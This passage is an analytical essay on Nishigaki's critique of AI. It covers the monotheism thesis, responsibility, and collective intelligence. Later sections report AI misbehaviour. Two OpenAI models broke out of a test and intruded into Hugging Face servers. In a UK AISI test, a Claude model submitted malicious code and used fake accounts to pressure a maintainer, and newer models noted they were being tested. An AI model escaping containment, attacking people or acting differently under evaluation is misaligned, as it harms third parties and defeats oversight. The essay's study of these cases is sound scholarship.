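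Satoko Fujiwara, a scholar of religion at the University of Tokyo, also doubts that singularity theory came out of Christianity. Fujiwara's slides *AI時代の宗教と宗教学* ("Religion and Religious Studies in the Age of AI") list this claim as a common kind of reduction to religion. Fujiwara accepts that the imagined machine resembles an all-knowing single God, but points out that the resemblance does not show that one idea caused the other. Fujiwara's counterexample is another Christian idea, that a machine can never have a soul, in the sense of autonomy and agency, unless God puts one there. Apart from the exception for God, this is very close to Nishigaki's own view of machines. If Christian origins discredit belief in superintelligence, they also discredit Nishigaki's denial that machines can be autonomous.

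Fujiwara suspects that people use religion to explain whatever seems strange to them. At a European conference on religion, Fujiwara gave a paper on Mindar, a robot that represents the Buddhist figure Kannon. A European listener found the robot frightening and concluded that Japan really was a land of animism. A Japanese critic who attributes American enthusiasm for AI to the Trinity may likewise be using religion to explain something that seems strange.

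These ideas may also have other origins. Kawashima thinks the core ideas of AI formed when a very old human wish to build mechanical life and minds combined with thinking in terms of information, which from the middle of the twentieth century led people to see more and more in common between humans and machines. This account does not require any particular theology. Fujiwara places the transhumanist wish for greater abilities and an ageless body in a long shift from salvation after death to salvation in this life. The shift includes Japanese new religions such as Tenrikyo and Soka Gakkai, which promised relief from poverty, illness and conflict.

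The weakest part of the chapter concerns Jewish computer scientists. According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki notes that many leading figures in computing, including Kurzweil and Google's founders, have Jewish roots, and takes this as a sign of Jewish influence on the field. Ancestry is a poor guide to what a person believes. Joseph Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family fled Nazi Germany, became one of the best-known critics of AI. The remark also doesn't fit Nishigaki's argument, because he blames the doctrine of the Trinity, which Judaism rejects. Kurzweil had his religious education in a Unitarian church, and Unitarianism is named for its denial of the Trinity. The chapter would lose nothing without the remark, and explaining a profession by the influence of Jews has an ugly history.

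### Tokyo and Beijing

If belief in superintelligence depended on monotheism, it should have trouble spreading in Japan and China. In September 2015 more than 600 people attended a "Singularity Summit" in Tokyo that the economy ministry officially supported, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015). Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University, who had published a book on "the 2045 problem" in 2012, told the audience that countries that achieved the singularity would gain immense power and that those left behind would sink to the level of developing nations. Matsuda put the ratio of research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan at 100:10:1 and said Japan was certain to lose if nothing changed.

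Matsuda's hopes rested partly on Motoaki Saito, whose company PEZY Computing was working toward a supercomputer in the 10¹⁸ range. The appeal "Let's trigger the Singularity from Japan" may well be Matsuda's, because the speaker goes on to say that "Mr. Saito" will build the hardware and that young people should write the software. It is usually attributed to Saito, including in the English version of the Dentsu-ho article.

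Either way, the appeal was to national survival. The audience was hardly the poor majority Nishigaki describes, although Matsuda did fear that a whole country would be left behind. Tsukasa Makino, a researcher at an insurance group's institute, was similarly practical with a study group at the communications ministry. In *イノベーションと技術的特異点* ("Innovation and the Technological Singularity", 2018), Makino warned that established ways of working and doing business would stop being effective.

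These examples are consistent with Nishigaki's account of where the idea came from. Matsuda used Kurzweil's dates, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who helped found a Japanese group to build general AI modelled on the whole brain, took up the work after attending a conference in Oxford in 2012. But the Japanese advocates found their own reasons to want what they had borrowed from the West, which counts against the claim that people need a monotheist culture to accept the idea.

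The Chinese case concerns fear more than hope. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter version on 27 November. The passage is a single sentence in an essay mostly about other matters, such as the gap between rich and poor countries. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan writes that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital.

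Here too the vocabulary is partly Western. In July, Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"), used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips and quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. It also gave the contrary view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. But Zhong was writing about an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which two of its models broke out of a closed security test that month and intruded into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A reader can find that incident concerning without any inherited picture of the end of the world.

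### How Japanese readers received the argument

Published criticism of the monotheism thesis is scarce. The most detailed response is Yamamoto's favourable review, published in a Yamaguchi University philosophy journal in March 2019. Yamamoto praises Nishigaki's cool view of the AI boom, shares his emphasis on the observer, and worries that the singularity story could spread among poor people and lead the world toward ruin. He summarises the church history at length, but does not include it among the four strengths he discusses and never asks whether it is correct. Yoneyama's two-page review from the same year is about a different book, *The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics*, so it doesn't show how readers received 『AI原論』.

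Ishida owes Nishigaki a great deal and says so, calling his criticism the most persuasive available. Of the six obstacles to the singularity in Ishida's paper, five come from Nishigaki:

- the confusion over what kind of knowledge AI seeks
- the difficulty of connecting symbols to what they mean
- the gap between autonomous and heteronomous systems
- naive realism
- the goal of omniscience

Ishida's paper wrongly defines speculative realism as the view that the world appears as it does because humans see it that way. That view is close to correlationism, which the speculative realist Meillassoux set out to refute.

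The sixth obstacle is Ishida's own. Computers run on logic, and logicians have never produced a language that can express everything humans can say, so Ishida concludes that the singularity is impossible in principle until they do. This requirement is too strict, because humans have no such language either and a machine needs only to do better than humans. Ishida is also less opposed to the future than Nishigaki is. The paper is mainly about "Homo Machinalius", an imagined humanity merged with machines, whose members could exchange bodies and memories at will and so would no longer have a fixed self. Ishida thinks that present technology cannot lead there but that a later breakthrough might.

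Direct replies to Nishigaki from AI researchers are hard to find. The closest is the single-mechanism theory of Nishiyama, Matsuo and Kobayashi. Nishiyama says the theory would overturn the belief that human intellect stands apart from everything else, and the division between mind and matter. It does not address Nishigaki's history of religion.

Japanese publishers also give plenty of space to the ideas he rejects. Kodansha published 『AI原論』, and its website carried Miyamoto's friendly review of 『AI人類学』 in June 2026. In September the same site published Aki Nakano's *超知能は人類を滅亡させない* ("Superintelligence Will Not Destroy Humanity", 2026), a review of a book whose publicity urges readers to redesign civilisation so that people can live alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October a Kodansha editor recommended a guide to the coming "AGI era" to anyone who still thinks that human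 extinction by AI is nonsense. These sales pitches do not answer Nishigaki, but they suggest that many Japanese readers now want to know what to do about superintelligence, regardless of the idea's religious origins.

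## Misuse, responsibility and AI as an aid to human judgement

Nishigaki expects people who already have money or authority to rule through machines, rather than machines to seize power themselves. He thinks others will let these people rule because nobody can tell whom to blame. He discusses blame in the fourth chapter of 『AI原論』 and this new kind of rule in the fifth, and Yamamoto summarises both chapters.

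### Can anyone blame a machine?

According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki considers two views of free will. The first is that a decision is only the result of chemical changes in the brain, so free will does not exist. The second is compatibilism, which Nishigaki takes to mean that people are responsible for an act if they could have chosen otherwise. He argues that an AI has no real alternatives, because it is a heteronomous system that follows its algorithm. An AI therefore cannot be responsible for anything on either view.

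The argument about compatibilism is too quick. Compatibilists think free will can exist even if every event has a cause, so following rules does not by itself rule out free will. A chess program compares thousands of moves and would have played a different one if that move had scored better, which is close to what some compatibilists mean by being able to do otherwise. A simpler reason not to blame the program is that it has no money to pay compensation, and punishing it would not help anyone it had harmed.

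Nishigaki returned to the question in 『AI倫理』 ("AI Ethics", 2019), written with Shigeo Kawashima. Sakurai (2020), in *AIと倫理* ("AI and Ethics"), quotes the book's position that a being can have free will, and be a moral subject who can answer for its acts, only if nobody can completely predict what it will do. Sakurai takes this to exclude AI, since a programmed system is predictable. But Nishigaki and Kawashima admit that even designers struggle to predict in detail what an AI that learns and revises itself will do. Such an AI seems to come close to meeting the condition. To exclude it, they have to say that prediction remains possible in principle, which is Nishigaki's older argument about replaying the machine.

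The legal scholar Takehiro Ohya describes the law as tracing responsibility from a person's will to their act. Sakurai concludes from this that an AI without a will is a tool, so an injured person can pursue whoever made or used it. However, it is not always clear who did what.

### The investor's excuse

Nishigaki gives the example of someone who makes a bad investment and says that an AI told them to. Suppose a retired teacher asks a broker's chat service where to put ten million yen. It recommends a fund, she buys it, and she loses three million. They may all be telling the truth when she says she followed the advice, the broker says no employee chose the fund, and the company that built the model says the broker wrote its instructions.

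Nishigaki sees two further difficulties. The teacher may not know whether a person or a program answered her. Her decision may also have followed a long exchange in which she asked for quick growth, the service suggested three funds, and an employee then phoned to praise one of them. In that case, nobody can say exactly where her own judgement ended. Nishigaki fears that the concept of responsibility could collapse in such cases, leaving a society in which some people use AI to control others and nobody is held responsible for the damage.

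His theory of machines suggests a partial remedy that Yamamoto does not mention. If anyone with the program and its inputs can replay it, investigators can rerun the teacher's conversation without the broker's instructions. They would have to do so many times, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If the chatbot then rarely recommends the fund, the instructions made the difference. Investigators could not test a human salesman this way. They cannot replay the teacher either, so the test would not show what she would have done on her own. It also depends on the broker keeping records and letting outsiders use them.

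Courts can assign responsibility without determining each contributor's exact share in a decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Nishigaki had predicted a very similar excuse six years earlier. The Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

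The excuse may become more persuasive if people believe that chatbots have minds. An opinion piece in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026), *論説：AIの「意識」論争は何を隠しているか* ("What the Debate over AI 'Consciousness' Hides"), warns that treating AI as conscious could help companies escape responsibility for harmful products. Nishigaki's denial that machines have minds would remove the excuse, but the law does not need to settle that question to hold companies responsible, since owners can be held liable for their dogs' bites even though dogs are conscious.

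### Oracles and credit scores

In the fifth chapter Nishigaki turns from people who make excuses to people who want power. Those who run an AI can secretly manipulate it. If they also present it as a kind of subject and persuade the public to treat its output as a divine oracle, he writes, the result will be "a skilful religious domination of the 21st century". He compares this to how conquerors took a religion founded to save the poor and used it to destroy cultures and exploit people of colour. The warning doesn't depend on his claim that belief in superintelligence descends from monotheism, since people can defer to a machine for many reasons, including laziness.

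Nishigaki also worries that organisations will use AI as a cover for racial discrimination, since it can sort and label people very efficiently. Yamamoto adds that lenders already use AI to score creditworthiness, and courts use it to predict who will reoffend. Yamamoto also says that a system trained on biased records can discriminate without anyone intending it to.

Credit scores are harder to challenge than weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day. A lender finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. If a score leads the lender to wrongly reject people from one district, its records show no error, and a new model trained on those records may repeat the mistake. Replaying the machine helps here too, because an auditor can change the address on an application and see whether the score changes. This test can still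 miss discrimination, since an applicant's school or employer may reveal much the same information as the address.

Sakurai wants managers and officials to learn the dangers of the AI they use and to be able to explain its decisions. He also asks ordinary users to watch whether operators choose suitable training data. That is a lot to expect of a rejected borrower, who will never see the data. A regulator with a right to inspect the data could check this much better.

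### Rules that come from empathy

『AI倫理』 focuses more on how people arrive at rules than on the rules a machine should obey. Nishigaki and Kawashima relate a society's norms, people's actions and individuals' moral views to one another. In the passages Sakurai quotes, each person's moral views grow out of a life that nobody else could live for them. Through empathy, people imagine how others feel and what they stand to lose, so they tend to set norms that protect one another's happiness and dignity. Society should form its norms from these individual views through collective intelligence (集合知), meaning judgement reached by combining the views of many different people. AI can help with this work but has no moral view to contribute.

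Empathy is an uneven foundation for ethics, because people feel it most readily for those who resemble them. Members of a majority could empathise with one another and still write norms that harm a minority. Nishigaki and Kawashima have an answer, since they insist that every individual is irreplaceable and deserves respect. But that principle has to correct people's empathy, so it can't simply be a product of that empathy.

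They also want engineers to design AI agents that follow society's norms. They reason that an agent works as instructed and forms no moral views of its own, so it will follow the norms exactly. They make an exception for AI that revises itself, because its compliance would be hard to check.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Something close to that exception occurred in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

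The institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave when they believed the situation was real.

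"Misuse" is a poor word for the UK AISI cybertesting incident, because it suggests a person with a bad purpose, like the broker who steers customers towards its own funds, and nobody at the institute wanted to attack a stranger's project. Nishigaki could answer that people were still responsible, because they built the model, turned off its safeguards and connected it to the internet. He could add that the institute was able to replay the scenario, which he treats as the mark of a heteronomous system. He would probably not find it strange that a model described an attack as harmful and then carried it out, because in his view the description is only plausible text, with no moral view behind it. Anthropic (October 2026), in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and Nishigaki would presumably object that a machine cannot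 be dishonest.

This answer addresses blame but does not reduce the danger. Controlling who uses AI and for what could protect a society from people with bad purposes, but it would not have stopped this attack. Because a system without a will can still do things that nobody wants, somebody also has to find out what a model will do when its users mean no harm, and Nishigaki's theory gives little help with that. The incident also shows a flaw in the reasoning of 『AI倫理』. A machine without moral views may still break the norms its designers chose, even if it isn't revising itself as it works, because training may already have produced behaviour they did not intend.

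### The third way

Two months before that test, Nishigaki published 『AI人類学』, subtitled 生成AI時代の超倫理 ("super-ethics for the age of generative AI"). According to the National Diet Library's record, the first part is titled "Doubts about Generative AI" and the second chapter "The Causes of Japan's Digital Defeat", so the book is also about Japan's record with computers. In the description that accompanies Miyamoto's review, the publisher calls the spread of chatbots irreversible and recommends the book to everyone who can no longer live without AI. Rejecting AI is therefore no longer a realistic choice, which explains why Nishigaki wants a third way.

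The description contains no definition of "super-ethics". The prefix 超 can mean "super" or "beyond", and it also begins the Japanese word for superintelligence, 超知能. Given the 2019 book, the most likely meaning is an ethics that goes beyond lists of rules for machines to address how people should live among machines, but this is a guess.

At the end of 『AI原論』, Nishigaki recommends developing computers as intelligence amplifiers (IA), which strengthen people's thinking instead of replacing it. The idea is much older than his book. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote about designing an "intelligence-amplifier" in 1956, and the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed "augmenting human intellect" in 1962.

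Using AI as an amplifier makes blame harder to assign in one respect, because the better a program fits into someone's thinking, the harder it is to say which of them made the decision. In the Asahi interview of May 2026, Nishigaki advises people to use AI for things they can judge for themselves. Someone who has forgotten how to write a Chinese character, or who wants a piece of English checked, can see whether the answer is reasonable. This partly solves the problem, since a person who has checked an answer and accepted it can fairly take responsibility for it.

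Taken strictly, the rule excludes many of the cases where people most need help. The retired teacher asked about funds because she could not judge them. Patients cannot judge most diagnoses either, but they rely on doctors who have a licence, a record and a duty to answer for mistakes. The rule would be more useful if it let people rely on AI whenever someone answerable to them could judge the result. Checking work is also often easier than doing it, so people can use AI for some things they could not have produced themselves. However, a fluent wrong answer may convince a reader who half knows the subject.

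In schools, the rule leads to caution. Nishigaki calls it the height of folly to train children who are still acquiring language to use AI uncritically, and he sees little value in a child learning to write good prompts quickly. Kuniyoshi Sakai, a neuroscientist of language at the University of Tokyo, goes further and wants schools to ban AI altogether (*青少年のAI使用を全面禁止せよ*, "Ban All AI Use by Young People", Bungei Shunju, November 2026). The two positions are nearly the same for a six-year-old, who can judge very little of what a chatbot writes, but they differ more for a sixteen-year-old, who could use AI to check an essay on a book she has read.

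### When a crowd guesses better than its members

Nishigaki's other alternative to the oracle is for people to think together, the subject of his 2013 book 『集合知とは何か』 ("What Is Collective Intelligence?"). In the 2026 interview, he argues that because people's experiences lead them to different hypotheses, they need to take time, look for common ground with those who disagree, and find the best answer available at the moment. He regards this as democracy and thinks education should prepare people for it.

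The American social scientist Scott Page has given a precise account of how differences can help a group. It is unconfirmed whether Nishigaki uses Page's formula, but it makes part of the case for collective intelligence easy to examine. Let *θ* be the true value of some quantity, *sᵢ* the guess of person *i*, and *c* the average of all *n* guesses. Then

(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*sᵢ* − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*sᵢ* − *c*)²

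The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. This follows from writing each person's error as (*sᵢ* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because the guesses' differences from their average add up to zero.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 130. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The crowd's guess is the mean, 110, and the variance of the guesses around it is 266.7. Subtracting this variance from the average squared error gives 100, which is the square of the crowd's error of 10. The crowd does much better than its average member, but here it does no better than the people who guessed 90 and 110.

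The formula is true of any set of numbers, so it does not show that crowds are wise. If the three people guess 110, 130 and 150, their guesses vary as much as before, but the crowd is now wrong by 30 because its members share a bias that averaging cannot remove. More variety does not always help. Guesses of 50, 110 and 170 have a variance of 2,400, nine times the original figure, yet the crowd's guess is still 110. The extra variety only cancels out the members' larger mistakes. Differences within a group improve its guess when they come from members knowing things that other members do not.

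The formula also requires a true value, *θ*, such as the size of next year's harvest. The norms that Nishigaki and Kawashima want people to create together have no such value. When citizens disagree about how to weigh privacy against safety, there is no *θ* to measure their errors against, so the case for combining their moral views has to rest on respect for each person.

### Ten forecasters and ten bots

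Page's formula does not require the guesses to come from people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The gap had been similarly small that spring, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

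Bots now forecast the near future as well as a team of skilled people, which counts directly against the advantage Nishigaki claims for human hypotheses over AI's reliance on past data. Accuracy alone is therefore no longer a good reason to prefer a human group for such forecasts, and most human groups forecast less well than professionals.

If the bots and the people are equally accurate but make different mistakes, Page's formula implies that the average of their forecasts will have a smaller squared error than either team's own. This is a reason to use both rather than replace the people with bots. A mixed group is also close to what Nishigaki means by an intelligence amplifier, as long as people can question the bots' forecasts and see how earlier ones turned out.

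Metaculus can score forecasts because each question eventually has an answer, but much of what a democracy decides can't be scored this way. A coastal town considering a sea wall might ask bots how likely a serious flood is in the next thirty years, and their estimate might be the best available. The residents would still have to decide how much to pay for safety and whether they could bear to lose their view of the sea.
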